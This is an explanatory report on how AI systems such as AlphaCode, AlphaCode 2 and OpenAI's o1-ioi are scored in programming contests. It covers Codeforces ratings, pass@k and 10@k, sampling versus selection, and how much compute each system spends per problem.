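# Compute and scores in AI competitive programming from AlphaCode to IOI 2025

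## How contests score programs and how compute per problem is counted

In competitive programming, people write programs to solve algorithmic problems within a time limit, and a server grades the programs automatically. The first such contests date from the 1970s. Since 2022, researchers have also used them to measure language models, which have gone from the level of a median competitor to gold-medal scores at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Scores may rise because the model writes better programs, because the system around it chooses better among them, or because the developers use more computation on each problem.

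### What a contest problem is

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example problem of medium difficulty called Backspace. The problem statement provides two strings, s and t. Someone types s letter by letter but can press Backspace instead of typing any letter, which deletes the last typed letter that hasn't already been deleted. The task is to decide whether t can be what remains at the end. The answer is yes for "ababa" and "ba", and no for "ababa" and "bb". The statement prints these and two more pairs with their answers, and such printed cases are called *example tests*.

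The *hidden tests* determine whether a program is accepted. In Backspace they may contain strings of up to 100,000 letters, and the program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. A program that tried every combination of keypresses would get the examples right but run out of time on a long string, while one that compares the two strings starting from the end passes. Most of the difficulty in contest problems is in getting from a correct method to one that is also fast enough.

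Researchers who grade programs on their own machines often lack the full hidden tests, so many wrong programs can pass. Li and colleagues took 50 problems that a small model had apparently solved and checked one program for each by hand. With about 12 tests per problem, 62% of the programs were wrong. After the researchers added generated tests and dropped problems with too few tests, the share of wrong programs fell to 4%, though another 42% were too slow for the real time limits. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *CodeElo* that about 30% of problems accept more than one answer, and each of these needs its own checking program. They needed neither the hidden tests nor the checking programs because they submitted their models' programs to the contest website.

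### Codeforces and its ratings

That website, Codeforces, runs live rounds with tens of thousands of participants and sorts them into divisions, of which Division 1 is the hardest. A participant's place depends on the problems solved, the time taken and the number of wrong submissions before each success. From these places Codeforces computes a rating similar to the Elo number in chess. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is, in the form that Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, give it:

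1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

To rate a model, researchers usually replay old rounds, work out where the model would have placed among the people who took part, and look for the rating that fits. Quan and colleagues do this separately for each contest. With n human participants rated r_1 to r_n and the model in place m, they solve for the model's rating r in

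m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Each term is the chance that one particular human beats the model, so the sum is the expected number of people ahead of a contestant rated r. (Strictly, that number is the rank minus one, but the difference matters only near the top of the table.) If 100 people, all rated 1,500, take part and the model comes tenth, the equation gives r of about 1,882. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, instead fits the rating to the difficulty of the problems. Codeforces gives each problem a number d such that a contestant rated d solves it half the time.

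The model's place in the standings, m, also depends on assumptions. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's researchers allowed ten submissions per problem, counted the problem as solved if any passed, and gave the model the median score of the humans who had solved it after the same number of failures. Quan and colleagues allowed eight attempts, penalized failures but not time, and left out Division 1 contests, which made up OpenAI's test set. Ratings from the two procedures are therefore not directly comparable.

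Zheng and colleagues measured how much such choices affect ratings. They started from two published ratings for the same version of DeepSeek-R1, 2,029 in the first report and 1,530 in a later one. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight reasoning model, which means that its parameters are public and that it was trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In their own runs, submitting failures before or after a success changed a rating by up to 394 points on a single contest. One model averaged 2,070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4. Another lost 329 points between its first and second runs on the same problems. These are extremes, from two contests per division. For DeepSeek v3.1, the order of submissions shifted the rating by an average of 17 points with three samples and 70 with nine, and averaging over a dozen contests should reduce the noise further.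 Still, a gap of a hundred points between ratings from two different papers is weak evidence that one model is better.

### The IOI and the ICPC World Finals

The IOI takes place over two days, with three problems and five hours each day. Each problem is worth 100 points, for a total of 600. The organisers split each problem into *subtasks*, versions with easier limits that earn their own points, and a program earns a subtask's full points only if it passes every test in it. The 2025 rules allow 50 submissions per problem and count the best result on each subtask. In the rules' example, a contestant's first program earns 30 points on one subtask and 10 on the other, and the second earns 0 and 40, so the final score is 30 + 40 = 70. Wrong submissions carry no penalty, but they count toward the limit of 50. After each submission, the grader reports the points for each subtask. For an unsolved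 subtask, it also reports how the program failed on one test, such as a wrong output or a timeout, without revealing the test. The IOI kept these rules for 2026.

Gold goes to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, so the score needed for it depends on that year's problems and contestants. According to IOI Statistics, the olympiad's results archive, the threshold was 359.71 in 2024, when 34 of 362 contestants won gold, and 438.30 in 2025, when 28 of 330 did. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold of 361.12 for 2026. The best human that year scored 498.27, according to Global Times (2026).

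A score of 400 would have won gold in 2024 and 2026 but silver in 2025. The gap between one system's 2024 score and another's 2025 score reflects differences in the problems as well as the systems, and differences in the problems can shift the gold threshold by nearly 80 points. Comparing two systems on the same year's problems is fair if neither has trained on them. Comparing each system's distance from its year's gold threshold is less precise, because the threshold also depends on who competed.

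The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) are for university teams of three who share one computer for five hours. In 2025 there were 12 problems, and a team got credit for a problem only when its program passed all the hidden tests. Ties go to the team with less penalty time, which is the total of the minutes until each accepted program plus 20 for every earlier rejected attempt at that problem. Rejected attempts at a problem the team never solves add no time, a rule stated in CERC's *General rules* for a regional round of the same contest. The top four teams receive gold. The 2025 winners solved 11 problems, according to CPHOF, an archive of contest results. Tsinghua University came fourth with nine problems and 865 penalty minutes, and Peking University came fifth with nine problems and 887 minutes, a gap slightly larger than the 20-minute penalty for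 one rejected attempt.

### Measuring generation apart from selection

All three contests limit or penalise submissions, which are programs sent to the official grader, but none limits *samples*. A sample is one complete attempt by the model, including any reasoning, that ends in a program. A system may draw thousands of samples and submit ten.

The usual measure of the samples themselves is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct when the grader checks all k. Pass@1 is generation quality, the chance that a single sample works. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Take a model that is right once in 1,000 samples:

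| Samples drawn | Chance that at least one is correct (pass@k) | Chance of solving the problem with at most ten random submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1% |

With 10,000 samples, the model has almost certainly written a correct program, but submitting ten of them at random is no more likely to solve the problem than submitting the first ten. The system needs *selection*, a way to choose submissions without seeing the hidden tests. Even a crude method helps. Li and colleagues discard every sample that fails the example tests, which removes about 99% of samples in their system. If the same happened here, around 100 programs would survive, about ten of them correct, and submitting ten survivors at random would solve the problem about two times in three. *Clustering* then groups programs that give the same outputs on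 generated inputs, so that the system can avoid submitting the same mistake twice.

Li and colleagues therefore use *10@k* for contest conditions, the share of problems solved when the system draws k samples and may submit only ten. Pass@k is the upper bound, the score under *perfect selection*, where every sample could be submitted and the best one counted. *Coverage* is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. 10@k is coverage multiplied by the fraction of covered problems for which a correct program is among the ten submitted. A system can improve through either factor, and you can't tell which from the final score alone.

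Models with the same average pass@1 can have different coverage, which is the share of problems solved by at least one sample. If a model is right once in 500 samples on half the problems and never on the rest, its average pass@1 is 0.1%, but its coverage cannot exceed 50%, however many samples it generates. Pass@k at small k is therefore a poor guide to pass@k at large k.

In practice researchers do not know p. They draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k for each problem as

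1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and n is at least k. They then average over the problems. The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and the fraction in it is the probability that k samples drawn from the pool without replacement all fail. Since any k of the n samples are as good as k fresh ones, the estimate is right on average. The obvious shortcut, putting c/n in place of p in the earlier formula, comes out too low on average. With n = 200, the pool size in *CodeGen* (2022), and one correct sample, the estimate of pass@100 is exactly 50%, because half the pool has an even chance of including the good one. The shortcut gives 39%.

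Because the IOI gives partial credit, it needs a different measure. *Score@k* is the average score over repeated runs when the system draws k samples per problem and the best result on each subtask counts. The two submissions in the IOI's own example earned 40 points each, so as samples they would have a Score@1 of 40 and a Score@2 of 70, although neither program scores 70 by itself. For k above 50, the measure assumes more submissions than the rules permit, so a Score@200 above the gold line is not a gold-medal performance.

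### Four ways to spend

The simplest way to use more compute on a problem is to generate more samples in parallel, which raises coverage without changing the quality of each sample. A five-hour contest limits how long a model can think but barely limits the number of samples. OpenAI's researchers point out that, with enough hardware, producing and ranking all the candidates takes hardly longer than producing the longest one.

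Longer reasoning within each sample can raise p itself. The same researchers report that their o1 model did better with more reinforcement learning and with more compute at the time of use, though the curves they publish for this are from competition mathematics. A higher pass@1 may therefore come partly from longer samples that use more compute, and not only from a better model. Some models also compile and run their own code while they reason, so one sample may contain several drafts and repairs.

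Systems also use compute to rank candidate programs, which a sample count alone doesn't include. A system may write extra test inputs, run thousands of programs on them, or use a trained scorer to grade each candidate.

The last option is to submit a few programs, read the verdicts, and generate new samples with those verdicts in the prompt. Ficek and colleagues do this in five rounds of ten submissions, which uses all fifty submissions the IOI allows. Each round of feedback is more informative at the IOI, which reports points for every subtask after each submission, than at the ICPC, where a team learns only whether its program passed.

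Sample counts are an unreliable measure of compute per problem. In 2022, AlphaCode drew up to a million samples per problem, each at most 768 *tokens* long (a token is roughly a short word or part of one). Ficek and colleagues let single samples run to 255,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, over 300 times as many. If every sample reached its limit, about 3,000 of these longer samples would contain as many tokens as a million of AlphaCode's.

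Tokens also differ in how much compute they take. As a rule of thumb, generating one takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter the model activates, plus more operations as the text gets longer. The two models of Ficek and colleagues activate 3 billion and 55 billion parameters, so a token from the larger model takes roughly 18 times as many operations. Calculating the operations used per problem requires the number of samples, their average length and the size of the model. OpenAI and Google did not disclose the compute behind their 2025 gold-medal results.

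## AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2: up to a million programs per problem

AlphaCode was the first AI system to reach roughly the level of a median Codeforces participant. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London (now Google DeepMind), announced it in *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* on 2 February 2022, ten months before the journal *Science* published the paper.

AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 predate reasoning models. AlphaCode's language models wrote a program directly after reading the problem statement, and nearly all of these programs were wrong, so the system drew up to a million samples per problem and submitted at most ten. AlphaCode 2 followed in December 2023 with a much stronger language model and the same limits on samples and submissions. Later systems perform far better than both, but the AlphaCode paper's experiments separate the effect of more samples from the effects of better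 training and better selection.

### Training the models

Li and colleagues trained five models with 300 million to 41 billion parameters. They pre-trained the models to predict the next token in 715 gigabytes of public GitHub code in 12 programming languages, then fine-tuned them to write a program from a problem statement. For the fine-tuning, they built CodeContests, a dataset of problems from Codeforces and older collections. Its training set has 13,328 problems, most with hundreds of correct and incorrect programs that people had submitted.

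All the training data was online by 14 July 2021, and the validation and test problems appeared after that date. To check whether old solutions could solve the new problems, the researchers ran one solution from each training problem on the validation problems. None of these solutions solved a validation problem, but when the researchers split the problems at random instead of by date, the same procedure solved 4.1% of them.

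The researchers also changed ordinary fine-tuning in several ways. They hid parts of the problem statement and trained the model to fill them in. To reduce overfitting, they used tempering, which sharpens the model's predicted probabilities during training. They added the problem's difficulty rating above each statement, along with tags for useful techniques, such as "greedy" or "number theory". They also added a line stating whether the program that followed was correct, so that the model could learn from wrong programs and still write correct ones on request.

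The last change, GOLD, suits training to the way AlphaCode uses its samples. Ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to every human solution in the data. AlphaCode needs only one correct program per problem, and any correct program will do. GOLD therefore multiplies each token's contribution to the training gradient by a weight that depends on P, the probability the model already gives that token:

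weight = max(√P, 0.05)

A token with probability 0.81 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.1. So the model learns most from the kinds of solution to which it already assigns high probability.

Because the model needed only one correct program per problem, the usual measure of training progress was also unreliable. In an early run, the 1B model's error in predicting human solutions to the validation problems began to rise after about 50,000 steps. Such a rise normally indicates overfitting, but the share of problems the model solved kept increasing. Li and colleagues suspect that the model was assigning less probability to unusual solutions and more to typical ones.

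### From a million samples to ten submissions

For a new problem, AlphaCode wrote half its samples in Python and half in C++. Codeforces publishes a problem's tags and rating only after the contest, so the system put a new random combination of tags and rating above the problem statement for each sample. It always included the line that marks a solution as correct.

The random tags made the programs more varied. *Gregor and Cryptography*, for example, is a problem with a short solution from number theory. In about 2,000 samples with each tag, the model solved it 29 times under "number theory" and 9 times under "brute force". Li and colleagues also tested the tags across the whole validation set, using the 1B model and 1,024 samples per problem. New random tags for every sample gave a solve rate of 13.5%, about the same as the 13.3% from the true tags. Random tags that stayed the same for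 all samples of a problem gave 11.9%.

The system then discarded samples that failed the example tests. An average of 0.73% of the 41B model's samples passed across the validation problems. Passing was weak evidence that a program was correct. With a million samples per problem, the 41B model wrote at least one program that passed the example tests for 108 of the 117 validation problems (92%), but it solved 40 of the 117 with clustering and ten submissions.

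Filtering could still leave thousands of programs for one problem. To cluster them, Li and colleagues trained a second model to write test inputs from problem statements. The correct outputs for these inputs are unknown, and some inputs break the rules of the problem, but comparing the programs' outputs still shows which programs behave alike. AlphaCode ran up to 8,192 of the remaining programs on 50 such inputs.

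It then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. If there were fewer than ten clusters, it went back to the largest and took another program from it. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. OpenAI's o1-ioi system used a similar clustering step in 2024, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*.

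To measure how much selection contributed, the researchers compared several selection methods on samples from the 1B model. When the system submitted ten samples at random, drawing more samples did not raise the solve rate, as expected. With filtering, the solve rate rose as the system drew more samples, and clustering raised it further when the pool was large. Clustering still solved far fewer problems than perfect selection would have, so the system often generated a correct program but did not submit it.

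### How the solve rate grows with the number of samples

These are the shares of CodeContests problems that the 41B model solved with clustering and at most ten submissions:

| Samples per problem | Validation set (117 problems) | Test set (165 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% | not reported |

The percentages overstate how many problems the system would have solved in a contest, because the CodeContests tests accept many programs that are too slow. On the validation set, the 41B model with 100,000 samples apparently solved 31.6% of the eight hardest problems, rated 3,200 to 3,500, but only 17.3% of those rated 1,200 to 1,500. Li and colleagues attribute the high rates on hard problems to the acceptance of slow programs and the small number of problems. On the test set, the model solved none of the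 12 problems in the hardest group.

Independent measurements also found slow programs. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) ran AlphaCode's published solutions to 22 problems, one in C++ and one in Python for each, on the largest inputs the problem statements allow. Eight of the C++ programs and five of the Python programs took more than five seconds, which the researchers attributed to unnecessary nested loops. This weakness affects comparisons between sample counts less, because the same tests grade every row of the table.

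On the validation set, successive tenfold increases in samples added 5.2, 5.6 and 2.4 percentage points to the solve rate. Li and colleagues describe such curves as approximately log-linear, meaning that the solve rate rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in samples. The formula for pass@k suggests a reason. If each sample solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds is low when k is far below 1/p and close to 100% when k is far above it, rising from 10% to 90% as k grows about 22-fold. Going from 1,000 samples to 10,000 therefore mostly adds solved problems with p between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If each tenfold range of p contains a similar number of problems, each tenfold increase in samples adds a similar number of solved problems.

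The probability p varied widely from problem to problem. On five problems that Li and colleagues examined closely, the share of correct samples from the 1B model ranged from 0.17% to 12%. When they rewrote the five statements to make the required method more explicit, the share rose at least threefold on every problem, and on one it rose from under 1% to 85%. Much of the difficulty of these problems was in working out the method from the story in the statement.

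The solve rate rises log-linearly with the number of samples, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of samples by the same factor. The 41B model gained an average of 4.4 percentage points per tenfold increase between 1,000 and a million samples. At that rate, going from 34.2% to 50% would take about four billion samples per problem.

The limit of ten submissions flattens the solve-rate curve at large sample counts. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 passes the example tests and that one in 100 of those is correct. With 10,000 samples, about ten programs pass. The system submits them all and has about a 10% chance of solving the problem. With a million samples, about 1,000 programs pass and about ten of them are correct, so pass@k is almost 100%. But if the system picks ten of the 1,000 at random, its chance of solving the problem is still about 10%. Clustering can raise that chance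 if the ten correct programs form one of the larger clusters.

Li and colleagues also found that larger models have steeper curves, so their advantage grows with the number of samples. Suppose one model gains 4 points per tenfold increase in samples and another gains 6, and both start at the same solve rate with 1,000 samples. To gain 12 points, the first model needs a million samples and the second needs 100,000. To gain 24 points, the first needs a billion and the second needs ten million. The ratio between them grows from 10 to 100, which is what Li and colleagues mean when they write that a better model needs exponentially fewer samples.

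The 41B model's curve was only a little steeper than the 9B model's. Without clustering, both solved 16.9% of the validation problems at 1,000 samples, and at a million the 9B model solved 30.1% and the 41B model 31.8%. By interpolation on the logarithmic scale, the 41B model reached 30.1% with about 340,000 samples, a third of what the smaller model needed. However, each of its samples took nearly five times as many operations, so it used more computation to reach that solve rate. Li and colleagues report that larger models do solve more problems with the same sampling compute once the budget is large enough. They also stopped training the 41B model early for lack of resources, so its curve probably understates what a model of that size could have done.

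### How many samples better training was worth

Because the researchers tested their changes at several sample counts, it is possible to express an improvement in training as a number of samples. They did this most carefully with the 1B model, fine-tuning at least three copies for each setting. These are its solve rates on the validation set with ten submissions:

| 1B model | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
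|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.7% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| With the five training changes | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| With the training changes and clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

With the training changes, the model solved 17.3% of problems at 10,000 samples. With ordinary fine-tuning, it solved 15.2% at 100,000 samples and 19.6% at a million. Interpolating between these two results on a logarithmic scale of samples suggests that the model with ordinary fine-tuning would need about 300,000 samples to reach 17.3%, about 30 times as many as with the training changes.

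The same calculation at 1,000 samples gives a factor of 26. The exact factor is uncertain because the solve rates have confidence intervals of up to about two points. At 10,000 samples, the factor is 17 using the ends of the intervals least favourable to the training changes, and 70 using the most favourable ends. One of the five changes, the tags and ratings, also made the samples more varied, so not all of the gain came from better individual programs.

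These training changes did not make the curve steeper. Between 1,000 and a million samples, the model gained 12.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 11.8 with the changes. The finding that better models have steeper curves comes from comparing models of different sizes, and it does not hold for every improvement.

Clustering did make the curve steeper, so that it rose 16.2 points over the same range. At 1,000 samples it made no measurable difference to the 1B model, since on average only about six samples passed the example tests and the system could often submit them all. At 100,000 samples, clustering brought the solve rate to 24.1%, almost what filtering alone achieved with a million. Adding clustering thus had the same effect as drawing about nine times as many samples at 100,000, but only about one and a half times as many at 10,000. The results for the 41B model are less consistent.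 At 1,000 samples, clustering added 4.1 points on the validation set and 0.8 on the test set, but those figures come from a single trained model.

Pre-training helped more than either. A 1B model trained only on CodeContests, without the GitHub code, solved 10.5% of problems with 100,000 samples, while the pre-trained model solved 12.4% with 1,000. Such comparisons leave out the compute used for training, which is needed only once, whereas sampling uses compute on every new problem.

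Li and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the model's design. They used separate components to read the statement and write the program, and a form of attention that needs less memory. The 1B model produced 4.74 samples per second on each chip, compared with 1.23 for a more common design that uses one component for both tasks. With 10,000 samples, the common design solved 18.5% of problems and the faster model solved 17.3%. But the faster model could produce nearly 40,000 samples in the time the common design took to produce 10,000. Based on the table, the extra samples would add about 2.5 points, roughly twice the common design's 1.2-point advantage.

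### AlphaCode on Codeforces

To compare AlphaCode with people, Li and colleagues entered it in simulated versions of all ten Codeforces contests held between 1 and 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. Codeforces graded the programs, so slow programs did not count. The system combined equal numbers of samples from the 41B and 9B models. This mixture had done best on the validation set but later turned out no better on the test set than the 41B model alone.

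In the paper's appendix, Li and colleagues report that they simulated running 7,500 of Google's TPU chips, half TPUv4 and half TPUv4i, for the length of each contest, but they don't give the number of samples per problem. The 1B model's sampling speed allows a rough estimate. If speed falls in proportion to model size and a contest lasts two hours, the chips could produce around 12 million samples, or between 1 and 2.5 million per problem in a contest with five to ten problems. The real number could be quite different, because large models run across several chips at once and the two kinds of chip differ in speed.

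AlphaCode submitted its programs in stages. It sent one after 10% of the contest time, or earlier if enough samples had passed the example tests. It sent five more by the halfway point and the rest by 90% of the contest time. Waiting longer gave it more programs to cluster but increased its time penalty.

Averaged over the ten contests and three evaluations, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the median participant. Its rank ranged from the top 20.9% in its best contest to the top 73.9% in its worst. The researchers estimated its rating at 1,238, higher than that of 72% of the users who had competed in the previous six months. On the day of the announcement, Codeforces user Una_Shem used a different procedure and got a similar rating of about 1,300.

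AlphaCode made an average of 2.4 submissions per solved problem, a figure that leaves out the problems on which it used all ten submissions without success. Contest rules do not limit submissions to ten, so Li and colleagues removed their own limit in the second and third evaluations. AlphaCode then ranked in the top 48.8%, with an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem. Part of the improvement from 54.3% to 48.8% comes from averaging over different evaluations. With the limit of ten, the second and third evaluations alone averaged 51.4%, so removing the limit improved the ranking by only 2.6 percentage points.

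The three evaluations used the same samples and differed only in the order of the samples, the test inputs for clustering and the random choices within clusters. Even so, the average rank with ten submissions was 60.3% in the first evaluation, 50.8% in the second and 51.9% in the third. In the first evaluation, the system failed to solve one easy problem, rated 800, within ten submissions. On the same problem, it made 345 wrong submissions before a correct one in the second evaluation and seven in the third. The samples included a correct program for this problem, but whether the system submitted it in time depended largely on chance.

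Most of the problems AlphaCode solved were easy. Over the three evaluations, it solved 23 different problems, 16 of which were rated 1,000 or less. The hardest was rated 1,800, but AlphaCode solved it in only one evaluation, after 91 wrong submissions. The hardest it solved within the limit of ten submissions was rated 1,700.

AlphaCode also had help in this test that it would not have had in a live contest. Some problems accept several answers, so a correct program may print something different from the example output and fail the filter. For these problems, the researchers replaced the example output with the one most human solutions produce, which they knew only because the contests were over. This affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved.

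### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system that follows the same steps as AlphaCode but uses a new language model. The developers started from Gemini Pro, a general-purpose Google model, and fine-tuned it with GOLD in two stages. The first stage used a larger version of CodeContests, with about 15,000 problems and 30 million human-written programs, and the second used a smaller, higher-quality set. The developers varied the training settings to produce several models, then divided the samples equally among these models to get more varied programs.

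AlphaCode 2 again drew up to a million samples per problem, now all in C++ and each with a random sampling temperature, which controls how predictable the model's choices are. About 5% of the samples passed the example tests, leaving 50,000 programs per problem on average. The system clustered these and kept the ten largest clusters. A second fine-tuned Gemini Pro model, called the scoring model, then estimated the probability that each program was correct, and the system submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster. AlphaCode could not distinguish between programs within a cluster, even though two programs that agree on 50 generated inputs can still differ on a hidden test.

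Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests in Division 2 or combined Divisions 1 and 2, each with more than 8,000 participants. AlphaCode 2 solved 33 of the problems (43%) with a million samples and up to ten submissions per problem. The AlphaCode 2 technical report gives 25% for the original AlphaCode, which would be 19 problems. It does not explain how the developers obtained this figure, and one of its charts labels AlphaCode's ranking as an estimate.

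The developers estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of participants on average, and better than 99.5% in its two best contests. The estimate includes a simulated time penalty, which assumes that the system works through the problems from easiest to hardest and finishes at the two-hour mark. A Codeforces user called Chilli found the accounts the system had used to submit its programs, reconstructed its results and estimated its rating at about 1,650. Under Codeforces's formula, a contestant with this rating would beat one rated 1,238 about 91% of the time, though the two ratings come from different contests and procedures.

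Chilli also worried that the test problems might have been in the training data. The technical report describes no check for this, but one of the developers replied publicly that the team had kept the problems out of training. Outsiders have only the developers' assurance for AlphaCode 2, whereas Li and colleagues had published the dates that separated AlphaCode's training data from its test problems.

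### What "10,000 times more sample efficient" compares

In the AlphaCode 2 report, Google DeepMind said the new system needed about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode with a million, making it "over 10000× more sample efficient". This figure compares two complete systems at one solve rate, about 25%, and doesn't account for the compute used per sample.

Most of the gain probably came from better programs. If 5% of samples pass the example tests, only about five of 100 remain on average, and the system can submit them all, so the clustering and the scoring model make little difference. The pass rate varies between problems, so selection would still matter on some of them, mainly easy ones where many of the passing programs are correct anyway. At 100 samples, AlphaCode 2 therefore lost little through selection, while AlphaCode at a million had to choose ten programs from thousands and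 often missed a correct one. The factor of 10,000 includes these losses, so the gain from program quality alone would be somewhat smaller.

Additional samples seem to have helped AlphaCode 2 about as much as they helped AlphaCode. The AlphaCode 2 report's figures show it solving about 25% of problems with 100 samples and 43% with a million, a gain of 18 points over four tenfold increases, or 4.5 points each. AlphaCode's 41B model gained 4.4 points per tenfold increase on CodeContests. The problems were different, so the comparison is rough, but AlphaCode 2's advantage seems to have been present already at small sample counts.

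Using fewer samples also does not necessarily reduce computation by the same factor. Google DeepMind did not publish the size of Gemini Pro or the average length of its programs, so outsiders cannot calculate the operations per sample. If each sample took ten times as many operations as one of AlphaCode's, 10,000 times fewer samples would mean 1,000 times fewer operations. Google DeepMind described AlphaCode 2 as too costly to operate at scale, presumably referring to the full million samples.

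They also published no experiment with the scoring model removed and no curve for perfect selection, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase from 25% to 43% came from better programs and how much from better selection. The report's curve of solve rates from one sample to a million covers only the complete system. The report also does not list the 12 contests, and *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024) notes that Google did not release the new version of CodeContests.

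*Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024) also makes a faulty comparison with AlphaCode. AlphaCodium is a procedure that calls a general-purpose language model 15 to 20 times to write one solution, or about 100 times for five. The paper counts a million calls for AlphaCode's results with 100,000 samples and ten submissions, apparently by multiplying the two numbers, and concludes that AlphaCodium is four orders of magnitude more efficient. In Li and colleagues' measure, however, the ten submissions all come from one pool of 100,000 samples. With one call per sample, AlphaCode made 100,000 calls, so the difference is three orders of magnitude. Even after this correction, the calls are not equivalent, because the models differ in size and the prompts and answers differ in length.

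## o1-ioi at the 2024 olympiad: 50 submissions against 10,000

Unlike AlphaCode's models, OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, is a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before its program. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to split a problem into steps, correct its mistakes and give up on approaches that fail. OpenAI also trained o1 to write code and run it in an isolated environment, so within a single sample it can check whether a draft compiles and passes the example tests, and then revise it. AlphaCode had to discard a sample that failed those tests.

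OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported Codeforces ratings for three models. GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, had a rating of 808, higher than 11% of human competitors. An early version of o1 called o1-preview reached 1,258 (62%), and o1 reached 1,673 (89%). OpenAI allowed each model ten submissions per problem. The contests took place from December 2023 onwards, after the models' training data ended.

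OpenAI mentions no selection step for these three ratings, so they are apparently based on ten samples per problem. AlphaCode, which drew up to a million samples per problem, had an estimated rating of 1,238, close to o1-preview's. The contests and rating procedures differed, so the comparison is rough. But the gap in sample counts is so large that a single sample from o1-preview must have been far more likely to be correct than one from AlphaCode.

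OpenAI did not publish the length of the samples, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from a better model and how much from longer samples. Running code may have contributed to the 415-point gain from o1-preview to o1, but not to the earlier 450-point gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview, because o1-preview was not trained to run code, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*.

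### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning on coding tasks, emphasizing hard problems. The extra training also covered writing C++, checking programs by running them, and answering in the IOI's required format. The resulting system, o1-ioi, could compile and run C++ programs while it reasoned.

The test-time strategy resembled AlphaCode's, with changes to suit the IOI's partial credit. For each subtask, the researchers removed the information about the other subtasks from the problem statement and drew 10,000 samples from the model. The model could then write a simple program that solved only an easy version of the problem. Human contestants often do the same, since few of them solve a whole IOI problem.

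To cluster the samples, the system needed test inputs that obeyed the subtask's limits. The model wrote programs to generate random inputs and validator programs to check them. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, so a few faulty validators could not block a good input. It collected 256 inputs per subtask and clustered the sampled programs by their outputs, whereas AlphaCode had used 50 unchecked inputs. Running 10,000 programs on 256 inputs takes 2.56 million runs per subtask, and the sample count does not include this compute.

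The system then scored every program on three things: the estimate of a learned scoring function, errors on the generated inputs, and failures on the example tests. The score of a cluster was

average score of its programs − penalty × number of submissions already made from it

The penalty kept the system from using all its submissions on one cluster. If the best cluster scored 0.90, the next best scored 0.80, and the penalty was 0.15, one unsuccessful submission would drop the first cluster to 0.75 and the system would turn to the second. OpenAI tuned the strategy specifically to the IOI, setting the weights by random search over simulations of the submission process on problems from earlier olympiads.

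OpenAI had already found that a learned scoring function could help choose among many samples. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one sample each. Taking the most common answer among 64 samples raised this to 83%, and ranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Unlike an AIME answer, which is a single whole number, an IOI submission is a program that has to be correct and fast on every hidden test.

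o1-ioi could make up to 50 submissions per problem. It took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the top program from the top cluster. It stopped submitting for a subtask once a program had earned full marks there. If a harder subtask included the solved one, a correct program for it also had to work on the easier inputs, so the system rejected any candidate whose outputs on those inputs differed from the accepted program's. The official grader's verdicts therefore affected which programs the system submitted later, though the model didn't write new programs in response to them.

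OpenAI's figures for the number of samples are inconsistent. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives 10,000 samples per subtask in its description of the strategy and its later comparison with o3, but 10,000 per problem in its account of the live contest. The problem Mosaic had at least five subtasks, so 10,000 per subtask would mean at least 50,000 samples for Mosaic.

### The result at the olympiad

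o1-ioi competed in the live event, with the contestants' ten hours and limit of 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. The threshold for a bronze medal was 216.97, according to IOI Statistics, so it missed a medal by about four points. OpenAI calculated that 50 random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average.

Human contestants have the same limit of 50 submissions. Jakub Łącki, a member of the scientific committee, told the national delegations that contestants very rarely reach it, according to the International Olympiad in Informatics' *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings*. On the first day, 370 contestants made a little over 8,000 submissions on three problems, or about seven each per problem. People mostly submit programs they have reason to think will work, while a system with 10,000 candidates has to choose which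 50 to submit.

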